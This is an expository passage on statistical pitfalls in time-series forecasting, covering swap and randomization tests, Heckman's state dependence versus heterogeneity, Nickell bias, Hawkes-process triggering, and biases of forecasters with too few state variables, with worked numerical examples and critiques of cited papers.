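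**Swapping** requires several records, such as experimental sessions. The analyst measures how well the neural activity in each session predicts the behaviour in that session, and adds up the results. The analyst then reassigns the behaviour records among the sessions in every possible way, refitting and adding up the results each time. If the true pairing does better than 95% of the possible pairings, the result is significant at the 5% level. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. It does not matter how each series drifts, because every pairing contains the same drifts. In his simulations the test was as reliable as it should be, without assuming that the series are stationary.

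The same idea would work for a forecaster that covers 20 pumps, by matching its forecasts for one pump with the faults of another. But a forecaster that captured only which pumps fail often would still pass, unless the reference forecast gave each pump its own base rate. Harris warns of a problem that is harder to remove. If both the recordings and the animal's performance get worse from one session to the next, the true pairing will score best even if the neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour.

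These methods are still needed when a model is tested on later data. Harris simulated sessions in which the neurons had no connection to the behaviour, then fitted a regression to earlier stretches of each session and forecast the later ones. The regression beat a forecast of the training average in 1% of sessions for the variable that alternated between two values, but in 61% for the continuous one. With randomly chosen test trials, the figure was 100% for both. A persistence forecast would probably have been much harder to beat.

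The most reliable test applies when the experimenter set one of the series at random. For instance, a task may switch at random times between blocks in which the stimulus appears mostly on the left and blocks in which it appears mostly on the right. The analyst generates many new schedules by the same rule and checks whether the recorded activity predicts the real schedule better than it predicts the new ones. This test is valid however the neural activity drifts. If the schedule depends partly on what the animal did earlier, simple re-randomisation is no longer valid, but *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) gives exact tests for that case.

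This is also the only test here that can establish a cause. In the example where an unmeasured driver H affects X one step before it affects Y, the observed X would pass the shift and swap tests because it does predict the next Y. If someone set X at random instead, the new schedules would predict Y as well as the real one.

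## Telling the effect of past events from lasting differences between cases

People often draw the wrong conclusion from a forecast that uses past events to predict later ones of the same kind, even when it beats a fair reference without leaks or luck. People who were out of work last year are more likely than others to be out of work this year, and bus drivers who have had an accident are more likely to have another. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates two explanations. One is state dependence, in which past events change the chance of future ones. For instance, someone may lose skills while out of work. The other is heterogeneity, in which lasting unobserved differences make some people more prone to the event than others. The past event is then evidence about the person but has no effect on later events.

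The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely, a short programme that keeps people in work also lowers unemployment for years afterwards. If people differ only in how prone they are to unemployment, the programme lowers unemployment only while it runs.

### Four urns

Heckman explains the possibilities with four urn schemes. Each person has an urn of red and black balls, draws one ball per period and puts it back. A red ball means the event happens. The schemes differ in what the urns contain and how the contents change.

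| Urns | Does a past red draw predict another? | Would preventing a red draw lower the later risk? |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, never changing | No | No |
| Different, never changing | Yes, however long ago it was | No |
| The same at first, with red balls added after each red draw | Yes | Yes |
| The same at first, with some balls replaced at random after every draw, whatever its colour | Yes, but less as time passes | No |

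Only the urns that gain red balls after a red draw show state dependence. The randomly refilled urns behave like the first section's machine, which could be sound or strained.

### A fleet with two kinds of machine

Suppose half of a fleet's machines fail with probability 0.1 in any month and the other half with probability 0.5. Each machine's failures are independent from month to month, and nobody knows which machines are which. Among the machines that failed this month, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% belong to the failure-prone half, so their chance of failing next month is 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.43. Among those that did not fail, 36% belong to the failure-prone half, so their chance of failing next month is 0.24.

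| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Fleet average, 0.3 for every machine | 0.210 |
| 0.43 after a failure, 0.24 after none | 0.202 |
| Bayes' rule applied to each machine's last 12 months | 0.176 |
| Each machine's true rate | 0.170 |

The forecast from last month's record has real skill, but preventing a failure doesn't change the machine's risk next month, which stays at 0.1 or 0.5. An engineer who mistook the gap between 0.43 and 0.24 for an effect would expect 100 prevented failures to avert another 19 the following month, when they would avert none.

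A regression makes the same mistake. Let *d*ₜ be 1 if a case has the event in period *t* and 0 otherwise, let *φ* be the case's own base level, and let *δ* be the true effect of an event in the previous period:

*d*ₜ = *φ* + *δd*ₜ₋₁ + noise.

A pooled regression fits one intercept to all cases, which pushes each case's departure from the average *φ* into the error. Its slope then settles at

*δ* + Cov(*φ*, *d*ₜ₋₁)/Var(*d*ₜ₋₁).

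The covariance is positive because cases with a high base level also had more events last period. For the fleet, *δ* is 0, the covariance is the variance of the failure rates, 0.04, and the variance of *d* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The slope is therefore 0.19, which equals the gap between 0.43 and 0.24.

Heckman's own version counts all past events instead of only the latest, but the argument is the same. He also shows that the error biases other estimates. Women with more children have usually worked less in the past, so a pooled regression that overestimates the effect of past work also underestimates the size of the effect of children.

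### Married women's employment

Heckman applied this to white American women who stayed married to the same man, using yearly records for 1968 to 1970. Of the 198 women aged 45 to 59, 87 worked in none of the three years and 78 worked in all of them. His model gives each woman an unobserved tendency to work, and she works if it is above a threshold. Each recent year of work raised this tendency by 1.46 standard deviations of its unmeasured part when he ignored lasting hidden differences between the women, and by 0.136 when he allowed for them.

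He describes this as an overstatement by a factor of ten, but that figure comes from his most general model. In the version he prefers, where hidden differences fade at a steady rate, the effect is 0.27, so ignoring them overstates it about fivefold. It is less certain that the effect is above zero at all. It is statistically significant at the 10% level in the general model, and at the 5% level only if the hidden differences vary by the same amount every year. Among 332 women aged 30 to 44, the estimate fell from 1.14 to 0.12, indistinguishable from zero.

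### Looking within each case

A single case's record is the natural place to start, because differences between cases can't affect it. If a machine's failure rate is the same early and late in a long record, however many failures it has had, there is no sign of state dependence, assuming nothing else, such as wear, changes the rate.

Short records from many machines can also help, if they cover at least three months. A second fleet of identical machines, each with a failure risk of 0.43 after a failure and 0.24 after a month without one, would look the same as the first over any two consecutive months but differ over three. The middle column of this table shows a third fleet, whose machines switch between the rates 0.1 and 0.5 with probability 0.1 each month.

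| Last two months | Risk if machines differ and never change | Risk if machines drift | Risk if each failure raises the next month's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| None, failure | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Failure, none | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| None, none | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

If each machine has a fixed failure rate and months are independent, the probability of a sequence depends on the number of failures, not their order. A simple test is to compare how often "none, failure" and "failure, none" occur. A difference rules out this model, but *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) warns that the test can't show whether state dependence, correlated noise or changing types caused it.

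The total number of events per case is not enough to tell the effect of past events from lasting differences between cases. Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalls research on accidents among London bus drivers. One model gave each driver a fixed accident rate, which differed between drivers. It fitted the yearly counts well and seemed confirmed. He and Grace Bates then worked out a model in which all drivers started out equal and each accident changed the chance of another, and it led to the same distribution of yearly counts. Counts of each driver's accidents in two successive years separated the models.

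Heckman points out that longer records cannot always separate the effect of past events from lasting differences. Suppose everyone has an urn with one red and one black ball, and returns each ball drawn along with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is then 2/3 after one red draw and 1/3 after one black draw. Now suppose instead that the urns never change, but the share of red balls varies from person to person, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any given sequence of draws from a randomly chosen person is exactly as likely in the second case as in the first, so no record of undisturbed draws, however long, can distinguish them. Changing the outcome of one draw could, because it would affect later draws only in the urns that gain balls.

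### Giving each case its own rate

The usual remedy for the pooled regression is to give each case its own intercept. This removes fixed differences, but in short records it creates a bias in the other direction, called the Nickell bias. Suppose a machine failed three times in 12 months. If one failure was in March, the other 11 months contain only two. The regression compares each month with an average that includes that month, so a failure seems to make failures in other months less likely.

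In the fleet, failures have no effect on later ones. But with a record of *T* months, the regression with a separate intercept for each machine gives an estimated effect that approaches −1/(*T* − 1) as more machines are added.

| Regression on the fleet | Estimated effect of a failure on next month's risk |
|---|---|
| Pooled, any length of record | +0.19 |
| Own intercepts, 3 months | −0.50 |
| Own intercepts, 13 months | −0.08 |
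| Own intercepts, 61 months | −0.02 |
| Truth | 0 |

When past events do have an effect, the bias is roughly −(1 + *δ*)/(*T* − 1), an approximation that *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) uses to check its estimates. Adding more cases doesn't help, and neither does regressing changes on changes, as *Back to Feedback* (2025) notes. *xtlp* (2026), which describes software for estimating responses several periods ahead, reports that own-intercept regressions for such responses have the bias whether or not they include past outcomes.

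The bias is predictable. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) proves for a linear model that the source of the bias does not depend on the cases' own levels, their starting values or the amount of noise. One common correction, the split-panel jackknife, uses the fact that halving a record roughly doubles the bias. In the fleet, the estimate is −0.042 from all 24 month-to-month pairs and −0.083 from each half of the record (12 pairs). Doubling the full-record estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-record estimates gives zero, the correct value.

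Cases may also differ in how strongly past events affect them. Suppose the persistence coefficient is 0 for half of a group and 0.8 for the other half, and both halves receive equally large random shocks. The average coefficient is 0.4. But the outcomes of the persistent half have 2.8 times the variance, so they get more weight in a regression with a single coefficient, and the estimate is about 0.59 even in long records. Hoskins, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in the Persistence of Health*, estimated a separate coefficient for each person in monthly health data on about 9,000 older Singaporeans, covering more than 50 months. They found that standard methods overstated average persistence, in some cases by as much as 100%, even after correction for the Nickell bias.

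### The start of the record

An analyst can avoid the Nickell bias by assuming a distribution of rates across cases instead of estimating an intercept for each one, but then has to model how the first observation depends on a case's rate. Suppose the analyst starts recording the fleet in January and assumes that half of the machines that failed that month are failure-prone, as in the fleet overall. The true share is 83%. With the assumed share, machines that failed in January and those that didn't have the same average underlying rate. The model therefore attributes the whole gap of 0.19 between their February failure rates to an effect of the January failures.

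The first observation therefore needs a model of its own, and the right one is often unclear. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) notes that the starting outcome is usually related to the hidden differences in an unknown way. Heckman handled this by predicting how much each woman had worked before 1968 from her education, family background and other recorded facts. This gives a valid test of whether past work has any effect, but only an approximate estimate of the effect's size.

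### Hidden differences that drift

Individual intercepts remove only differences that stay fixed over time. In the drifting fleet, failures have no effect, but a regression with individual intercepts would estimate a positive effect of about 0.15 in a long record.

The analyst therefore needs a model in which hidden differences can fade. In Heckman's most general model, the unmeasured parts of a woman's tendency to work had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. Fixed differences would give the same correlation over one year as over two. Steady fading would make the two-year correlation the product of the two one-year correlations, 0.915 × 0.918 = 0.84, which is close to the estimated 0.85. This is weak evidence, because three years of data provide only one two-year correlation.

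Such models also depend on assumptions that the data can't check. Heckman assumes that hidden differences affect work but that work doesn't affect them. He admits that this may be wrong, since women may learn more in years when they have a job, and his method would then count part of the effect of working as a hidden difference. Small recording errors can also change the results. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* (2009), the economist Dean Hyslop found that lasting differences mattered much less once the noise in his employment model could carry over from year to year, and he concluded that having children might not depend on the same hidden factors as working. Allowing for a fairly small share of misrecorded employment overturned his conclusions. This is plausible because a woman who works every year but has one year wrongly recorded seems to leave work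 and return, which looks like noise that carries over.

### Events caused from outside

The most direct test is to cause or prevent events from outside and see what happens later. For example, people who vote in one election are more likely to vote in the next, perhaps because voting is a habit or because some people always care more about politics. In *Voting may be habit forming*, Gerber, Green and Shachar tested these explanations with 25,200 registered voters, randomly choosing some to receive mail or a visit urging them to vote in 1998.

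Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, followed up an experiment from Michigan's August 2006 primary. Turnout was 31.1% among people who received nothing and 8.3 points higher among those who received a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records. In the August 2008 primary, turnout in the letter group was still about one point higher. The letter had changed the 2006 behaviour of only 8.3% of that group, so Coppock and Green divide the 2008 difference by 0.083, which gives an effect of 12.5 points among the people whom the letter caused to vote in 2006.

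With the experiment's four letters combined, voting in August 2006 raised turnout by 10.8 percentage points that November, 13.5 points in August 2008 and 8.9 points in August 2012. It had no clear effect on later November elections, so the habit seems specific to the type of election. The estimates apply only to people whom a letter could persuade to vote, not to habitual voters or people who never vote.

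The division is valid only if the letters were assigned at random, one person's letter did not affect other people's voting, and the letters affected later turnout only through the 2006 vote. The last condition is the most doubtful, because people may remember a letter that threatens to tell their neighbours. In a similar experiment in 2007, the researchers sent some recipients a reminder a year later, and the reminder changed turnout by 0.2 points (standard error 0.5). This is reassuring, although the original letter in that experiment was milder and listed only the household's own record.

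Coppock and Green also compared people who had just turned 18 at an election with people slightly too young to vote. Across the states they studied, voting in 2008 raised turnout in 2010 by about nine percentage points among those who voted because they were old enough. An engineer could run a similar test on the fleet by preventing failures in randomly chosen machines, but a repair that also made a machine more reliable would violate the same condition as a memorable letter. Records of ordinary repairs are weaker evidence, because mechanics may choose which machines to repair using knowledge that isn't in the data.

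### Contagion or a changing background

Earthquakes, crimes and trades are often recorded as a list of times, and the usual model for them is the Hawkes process, or self-exciting process. The rate of events at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + *n* × Σ *h*(*t* − *tᵢ*),

where *μ* is the background rate, *tᵢ* are the times of past events, and *h* describes how the influence of each event fades. The branching ratio *n* is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. If it is below 1 and the background is constant, it is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered.

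A changing background rate can look like triggering for the same reason that the mixed fleet looks like state dependence. Suppose events arrive independently, at 5 an hour on half of all days and 15 an hour on the other half. The average rate is 10 an hour, but it is 12.5 just after an event because most events happen on busy days.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, tested how badly differences in activity between days can bias a Hawkes model. For each trading day, they generated events at independent random times, matching on average the number of price changes in an S&P 500 futures contract that day, so the true branching ratio was zero. They then fitted a Hawkes model with a constant background to successive two-month stretches from 1998 to 2012, and the estimated branching ratio stayed close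 to 1. At that value, each event triggers one more on average, and the market seems to generate nearly all of its own activity. The estimate is probably so high because the model can only keep the rate high for a whole busy day through long chains of triggered events.

Smaller changes in the background rate can also inflate the estimated branching ratio. In simulated data with a true branching ratio of 0.5, a 40% difference in background rate between two halves of a record raised the estimate to 0.9. The standard check, which tests whether the model's residuals look random, didn't detect the problem.

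Filimonov and Sornette disputed another group's finding that real markets have a branching ratio near 1, which contradicted their own earlier estimates of 0.7 to 0.8. Their simulations show that the other group's method could produce a value near 1 without any triggering, but they do not establish the true value. Estimates can also be too low, either because a short record misses the triggers that came before it or because a background flexible enough to follow every burst of activity includes some real triggering. Subtracting the average daily pattern doesn't prevent overestimates, because days differ. On 18 September 2007, trading jumped after a surprise interest rate decision, and this method would count much of the jump as self-generated.

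The same problem has affected earthquake models, according to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024). Many newer models let the background rate vary. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) makes it depend on measured conditions and estimates their effects together with the triggering. This helps only if the measurements cover whatever drives the background rate. Some recent models still keep the rate constant over time, including the self-exciting model in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026), so a period in which shootings became more common for other reasons could look like contagion.

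### When a forecaster can ignore the distinction

Forecasting next month's failure probability for machines that nobody disturbs does not require knowing why past failures predict later ones. The forecast that uses each machine's last 12 months achieves most of the available skill. Similarly, the best forecasts for the urns that gain a ball of the colour drawn are identical to those for the matching urns that never change, after every possible record of draws.

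The distinction starts to matter if the mix of cases changes. If the operator retires failure-prone machines until they make up 10% of the fleet, the risk after a failure falls from 0.43 to 0.24. In the fleet of identical machines, where a failure does raise the next month's risk, the risk after a failure would stay at 0.43 if the operator retired some machines.

The distinction also matters at longer horizons if the forecast uses only the latest event. Applying the probabilities 0.43 and 0.24 each month implies that 3% of machines will go a whole year without a failure. The true figure is 14%, because machines in the reliable half of the fleet often go a year without failing. The forecast therefore exaggerates how often machines switch between good and bad spells, although each one-month forecast is correct on average.

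Heckman found a similar failure in real data. He fitted several models to data from 1968 to 1970 and used them to predict how many of the 198 older women would work in each of the next three years.

| Women who worked in | Actual number | Model with recent work but no hidden differences | Model with neither | Model with fixed hidden differences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three years | 96 | 145 | 36 | 140 |
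| Some of them | 26 | 51 | 125 | 23 |
| All three | 76 | 2 | 37 | 35 |
| Chi-square misfit (lower is better) | | 4,419 | 222 | 66 |

He concludes that using recent work as a stand-in for hidden differences is worse than using nothing. That ranking depends on the chi-square measure, which divides each squared error by the predicted number and so heavily penalises a prediction of 2 when the actual number is 76. Counting the women whom each model puts in the wrong one of the eight possible three-year work patterns gives about 89 for the model with recent work, 99 for the model with neither, and 47 for the model with fixed hidden differences. Part of the error in the model with recent work probably arose because it greatly overstated how much national unemployment discourages women from working, and unemployment was higher on average in the years being predicted.

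## How a model with too few state variables biases its forecasts

The forecast that used only each machine's latest month was correct on average one month ahead but badly wrong over a whole year. Errors like this are typical of a model with fewer state variables than it takes to describe the system. More data doesn't remove them, because fitting can only find the best model with that many state variables.

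### A slow component under noise

Suppose a series is the sum of two parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One part drifts slowly, with an autocorrelation of 0.95 from one step to the next. The other is white noise, a new random value at every step. An observer sees only the sum. Half of the sum's variance is noise, so the correlation between its present value and its value *h* steps later is 0.5 × 0.95ʰ.

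The simplest model with one state variable forecasts the next value by multiplying the current one by a fixed number, and multiplies again for each further step. The best multiplier is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. With it, the one-step forecast is right on average, whatever the current value.

Ten steps ahead, the model forecasts 0.475¹⁰ = 0.0006 times the present value, but the correct multiple is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.30. The one-step multiple, 0.475, is 0.5 × 0.95, because half of any departure from the mean is noise and the other half fades by 5% a step. The forecast should be halved for noise only once, but the model halves it at every step. If the present value is 2, the model forecasts 0.001 for ten steps later and the average outcome is 0.6, so the error is predictable from the present value, which the model already had.

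| Steps ahead | True slope | Model's slope | Variance explained by the model | Explained by a separate regression for each horizon | Explained by the best use of the full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 22.6% | 22.6% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.226 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.024 | 1.8% | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 0.299 | 0.0006 | 0.03% | 9.0% | 13.7% |

Even the one-step errors are predictable from the value before the present one, with a slope of 0.23. Least squares guarantees that they are uncorrelated with the present value, so a plot of the errors against the model's latest input would show nothing wrong.

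One fix is to fit a separate regression for each horizon, as in the fifth column. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this improves forecasts of linear systems. If the latest observation is the full state, rolling a one-step model forward gives lower error once there is enough data, because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. If the latest observation omits part of the state, separate regressions can have much less bias. They still ignore older readings, so in the example their forecasts are less accurate than those in the last column.

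Another repair is to keep a single multiple but choose it to fit all ten horizons equally well. The best value is then about 0.82. That is much too high one step ahead, where the share of variance explained drops from 22.6% to about 10%. Ten steps ahead, it still gives a slope of only about 0.14.

Keeping one running average works far better. Each update multiplies the old average by 0.724 and adds 0.226 times the new reading. The result is the best forecast of the next value, and multiplying it by 0.95⁹ gives the best forecast for ten steps ahead. The improvement comes from a better summary of the past, which here takes only one number.

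### Forecasters limited to *k* factors

Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Vedolin (2023), in *Model Complexity, Expectations, and Asset Prices*, analyze the general case. A series depends on *n* hidden factors, which evolve linearly with Gaussian shocks. Forecasters see the whole past of the series but not the factors, and they consider only models with at most *k* factors. They are otherwise ideal, in that they apply Bayes' rule to an infinitely long record and can choose any coefficients.

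Forecasters who initially give zero probability to models with more than *k* factors will never adopt a larger model, whatever the evidence. Their beliefs settle on the *k*-factor model closest to the truth, meaning the one whose next-step forecasts have the smallest average excess log loss. Forecasters who minimise the squared error of next-step forecasts choose the same model.

The forecasters' errors are predictable at some horizon from the values they have seen if *k* is below *n*, and at no horizon otherwise. Investment returns are predictable under the same condition. In this theory, a price is the current payoff plus the discounted price that investors expect next, so a return is the sum of investors' revisions to their forecasts of later payoffs. When those forecasts are biased, the revisions go in a predictable direction. In the earlier case of hidden drift in expected returns, the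 danger was instead an irrelevant predictor.

For one factor there is a simple formula. If ρₘ is the true correlation between values *m* steps apart, the error of an *m*-step forecast has a slope on the present value of

ρₘ − (ρ₁)ᵐ.

For the slow-plus-noise series, this difference is 0 at one step and about 0.30 (0.30 − 0.0006) at ten. Returns behave similarly. With one factor, the present value never predicts the next return, so a one-step-ahead test would detect nothing.

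The number of factors a series needs depends on whether the model has a separate term for measurement noise. Molavi and colleagues require the factors to account for every movement in the series, including noise, so the slow-plus-noise series needs two. A model with a separate noise term needs only one state variable for the same series. Molavi and colleagues also show that a *k*-factor forecaster is equivalent to one who remembers *k* running summaries of the past, one of which is the latest value. For the slow-plus-noise series, the two summaries are the latest reading and the running average.

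Molavi and colleagues also consider a market in which some investors know the true process. These investors reduce the bias in prices, but less than one might expect, because they allow for the mistakes that the others will keep making. Their formula, applied to the slow-plus-noise series without discounting, gives a slope of 0.43 for the return two steps ahead if everyone uses one factor, and 0.30 if nine tenths of investors know the true process.

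### Currencies and professional forecasters

Molavi and colleagues applied the theory to a puzzle about exchange rates. In principle, a currency with a high interest rate should lose enough value to cancel the extra interest. They compared a trade-weighted average of seven currencies with the US dollar, using monthly data from 1985 to 2021. When interest rates abroad were higher than in the United States, the foreign currencies earned excess returns at horizons of up to about three years and lost money at four to seven years.

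They then put the autocorrelations of the interest-rate gap into the one-factor formula, without using any exchange-rate data. The formula gave positive slopes up to 28 months and negative ones afterwards, so it reproduced the reversal but not the size of the effects. They attribute the difference in size to risk premia, which the theory leaves out. With ten factors, the implied slopes were much smaller at nearly all horizons.

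Matching the reversal without exchange-rate data is impressive, because the series made of a slow component plus noise could not have produced one. With two factors, a reversal after many months requires an interest-rate gap that tends to overshoot its average. But 37 years contain only about seven separate five-year periods, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than 444 monthly observations might suggest.

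Surveys provide a more direct test. Molavi and colleagues took the median three-month-ahead forecasts of interest rates in the United States and five other economies from 1998 to 2021 and measured how well past interest-rate gaps predicted the forecast errors. The pattern across horizons followed the one-factor formula fairly closely.

They also estimated *k* from the forecasts themselves. The procedure has three steps:

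1. Regress the forecasts on the past 10 to 20 monthly interest-rate gaps, which gives coefficients φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.
2. Arrange the coefficients in a square matrix, with φ₍ᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁₎ in row *i* and column *j*.
3. Test the rank of the matrix, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others. Apart from special cases, the rank equals *k* as long as *k* is no larger than *n*.

The test never came close to rejecting a rank of 1, with p-values of at least 78%. This is only modest evidence for one factor, because imprecise coefficients also make rejection unlikely. The slow-plus-noise series is also one of the special cases. Its best forecast gives past readings the weights 0.226, 0.164, 0.118 and so on, each 0.724 times the one before, so the weights form a matrix of rank 1. A rank of 1 therefore can't distinguish a forecaster whose model is too small from one who is forecasting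 that series correctly. The predictable errors in the surveys are better evidence that something was missing.

### Which variables a small model keeps

A forecaster who follows many series with few state variables has to neglect some of the series. *Simple Models and Biased Forecasts* (Molavi, 2023) shows which ones. If several independent series each fade at their own rate, the best model with one state variable forecasts the most persistent series perfectly and treats the others as pure noise.

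A model with too few state variables tracks the most persistent series even if that series barely varies. Molavi measures fit by log loss, and tracking a series with autocorrelation *a* improves the log loss by −½ ln(1 − *a*²), whatever the variance. The improvement is 1.16 for an autocorrelation of 0.95 and 0.22 for 0.6. A forecaster who minimised the sum of squared errors would instead track the less persistent of these two series if its variance were more than 2.5 times as large as the other's. So the variables that a small model drops depend on the score used to fit it.

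Molavi proves the result for systems whose correlation at lag k is no larger than the lag-1 correlation raised to the power k. The slow-plus-noise series does not meet this condition, because its correlation is 0.475 at lag 1 and then falls by only 5% per step. For more than one state variable, Molavi also assumes, among other things, that the forecasters use only the latest readings.

In these systems, a small model underestimates the persistence of the least persistent component and tends to overestimate that of the most persistent one. Consider a series in which half of each shock arrives again one step later and every departure from the mean fades by 20% a step. Its autocorrelation is 0.89 at one step and 0.12 at ten, but the best one-state model implies 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.30, at ten. The model's forecasts therefore fade too slowly, whereas in the slow-plus-noise case they fade too quickly.

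Molavi uses the result to explain why economies adjust slowly. In a standard model of business cycles, households that forecast with one state variable track the capital stock, the most persistent quantity, so their consumption responds slowly to a change in productivity. The 2024 revision of *Simple Models and Biased Forecasts* reports that one such macroeconomic model fits the data much better when agents forecast with simple models than when they are fully informed. The better fit supports the assumption but doesn't rule out other explanations, since other frictions also slow an economy down.

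Forecasters can also misjudge persistence for reasons other than missing state variables. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes experiments in which language models forecast series that had a single persistence coefficient, so one state variable was enough. Short-range forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, implied about the right persistence, but their longer-range forecasts implied too much. Smaller models' forecasts implied too much even at short range, as people's forecasts had in earlier experiments.

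### The "predictive-causal gap"

A model that keeps whatever is most predictable may drop what its user cares about. Kejun Liu's *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) claims that this is a structural limit of learning by prediction and that larger models have it too.

The basic set-up has two quantities, a "system" and an "environment" that drives it. An encoder compresses both into one number, and a predictor forecasts the next value of that number from its current value. The encoder's "causal fidelity" is the share of its sensitivity that goes to the system, so 1 means it responds only to the system and 0.5 means it responds equally to both. Kejun Liu trained small neural networks on 539 versions of this set-up, five times each. The mean fidelity over the 2,695 runs was 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs exceeded 0.70.

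A value of 0.49 means the typical encoder responded about equally to the system and the environment, although the paper describes this as tracking the environment instead of the system. Only 0.6% of runs were below 0.30. The result is more extreme in a version with linear encoders and 10 to 100 environment variables. The best encoder in that version hardly responded to the system at all (fidelity about 10⁻⁸), and with 100 variables its error was 92% lower than that of an encoder that used only the system.

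These comparisons use absolute squared error, which favours an encoder whose output hardly varies. In the worked example behind the paper's theorem, the error is 0.174 for an encoder that copies the system, 0.100 for one that copies the environment and 0.074 for the best mixture. But the variance of that mixture is only 0.074, so the predictor explains almost none of it, compared with 92% for the system alone and 96% for the environment alone. The theorem also requires the environment to dominate, but this mixture gives the system slightly more weight (0.72 against 0.69). The environment would dominate in a different example, such as one where it is quieter, but recording it in other units could reverse that, whereas Molavi's result does not depend on units.

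The same problem probably affects the networks. Their errors were 99.3% lower than those of the best linear encoders, which Kejun Liu interprets as better prediction. But the linear encoders had a fixed scale, and Liu mentions no such limit for the networks. Without one, a network can reduce its error just by shrinking its output.

Another experiment used recurrent networks to predict an oscillator driven by a slowly varying environment. A network was labeled "environment-dominant" if the environment's best correlation with any hidden unit exceeded the oscillator's by any margin. The label applied in 55% of 51 tasks when networks predicted both the oscillator and the environment, compared with 24% of 49 tasks when they predicted only the oscillator. With a required margin of 5%, it applied to one of the 100 networks, and the supplement calls this signal weak.

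Kejun Liu relies more on what happened after a change in the environment that included doubling its noise. The median error rose by 82% for networks that predicted both the system and the environment, and did not rise for those that predicted only the system. However, extra noise in the environment raises the error of any forecast of the environment. With the stated settings, the unavoidable variance of a one-step error is 0.000225 for the system, and for the environment it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004. If the forecasts were one step ahead, as the description suggests, even a perfect forecaster's error would have risen by 92% when predicting both, and not at all when predicting only the system. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the networks' representations were fragile.

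To measure fidelity, someone must also decide where the system ends and its environment begins. When the environment drives the system, a good forecast of the system has to use information about the environment. In the worked example, an encoder chosen to forecast the system's next value responds almost entirely to the environment and has an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for an encoder that copies the system. The first encoder has low fidelity even though it does not omit state. The paper extends its conclusions to language models, but all its experiments are on small synthetic systems.

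In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) give better evidence of the underlying problem. They trained encoders on simulated videos of a moving dot and real videos of a swinging pendulum, with visual noise added to both. In the usual training method, the model picks the true next frame from a set that includes frames from other videos. If the noise pattern stays fixed within a video, the model can identify the right frame from the pattern alone. As the noise got stronger, a simple readout of the dot's position or the pendulum's angle from the encoder became little better than guessing, and more or longer videos did not help. When the alternatives came from the same video, the noise no longer identified the right frame, and the encoder recovered the position or angle about as well as one trained on it directly. This remedy worked least well for noise that changed over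 roughly the length of a video.

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in models that predict what a robot's camera will see. Most image patches are static background, so a model's average error over all patches can be low even if it predicts movement badly.

### Why a short memory scores well on average

A model without the full state can also come very close to the best possible score. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves this for forecasters that use only a window of recent observations. If the entire past shares information *I* with the entire future, measured in the same units as log loss, then the best forecaster with a window of *ℓ* observations has an average log loss at most *I*/*ℓ* above that of a forecaster who has the full history and knows the true process. A window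 of *I*/ε observations therefore keeps the average excess to at most ε.

The proof sums the short-memory forecaster's expected excess loss over *ℓ* consecutive steps. At each step, this loss equals the information about the next observation that lies further back than the window and that the window doesn't also contain. The total is at most *I*, because it is part of the information the past shares with the future, so the average is at most *I*/*ℓ*. Whenever the distant past would have improved the forecast, the observation being forecast carries some of the missing information, and it stays in the window for the next *ℓ* steps.

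If the system has *n* hidden states, *I* is at most ln *n*, since the past can affect the future only through the present state. For an excess of 0.05, a window of 139 observations is enough with 1,000 hidden states, and 277 is enough with a million. This window length does not depend on how long the starting state influences the system, so the result holds even if that influence never fades. Sharan and colleagues also prove that a much shorter window would not be enough for some systems.

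The theorem concerns the best forecaster with a given window, and learning that forecaster can be very hard. Counting what followed each possible window requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the window's length. With two possible observations per step and a window of 70, there are about 10²¹ possible windows. Sharan and colleagues show that, under a standard kind of hardness assumption, no computationally efficient method can succeed with much less data on every such system.

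Many systems are easier to correct with a few past readings. For the slow-plus-noise series, a model that uses the last five readings explains 33.7% of the variance one step ahead, compared with 34.4% for a model that uses the full history. Ten steps ahead, the figures are 13.4% and 13.7%. Using five readings therefore removes nearly all of the bias that a single reading caused.

In other cases, a short window can miss the one fact a forecast depends on. For example, a lamp might run through cycles of 100 flashes, each red or green. The first flash is random, the next 98 follow a fixed pattern, and the last repeats the first. A forecaster who knows the pattern but remembers only the last 50 flashes is right 99% of the time, while one who remembers the whole cycle is right 99.5% of the time. Their average log loss differs by 0.007, within the theorem's limit of 0.014. But the entire difference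 comes from the last flash of each cycle, which the second forecaster always predicts correctly and the first predicts correctly only half the time.

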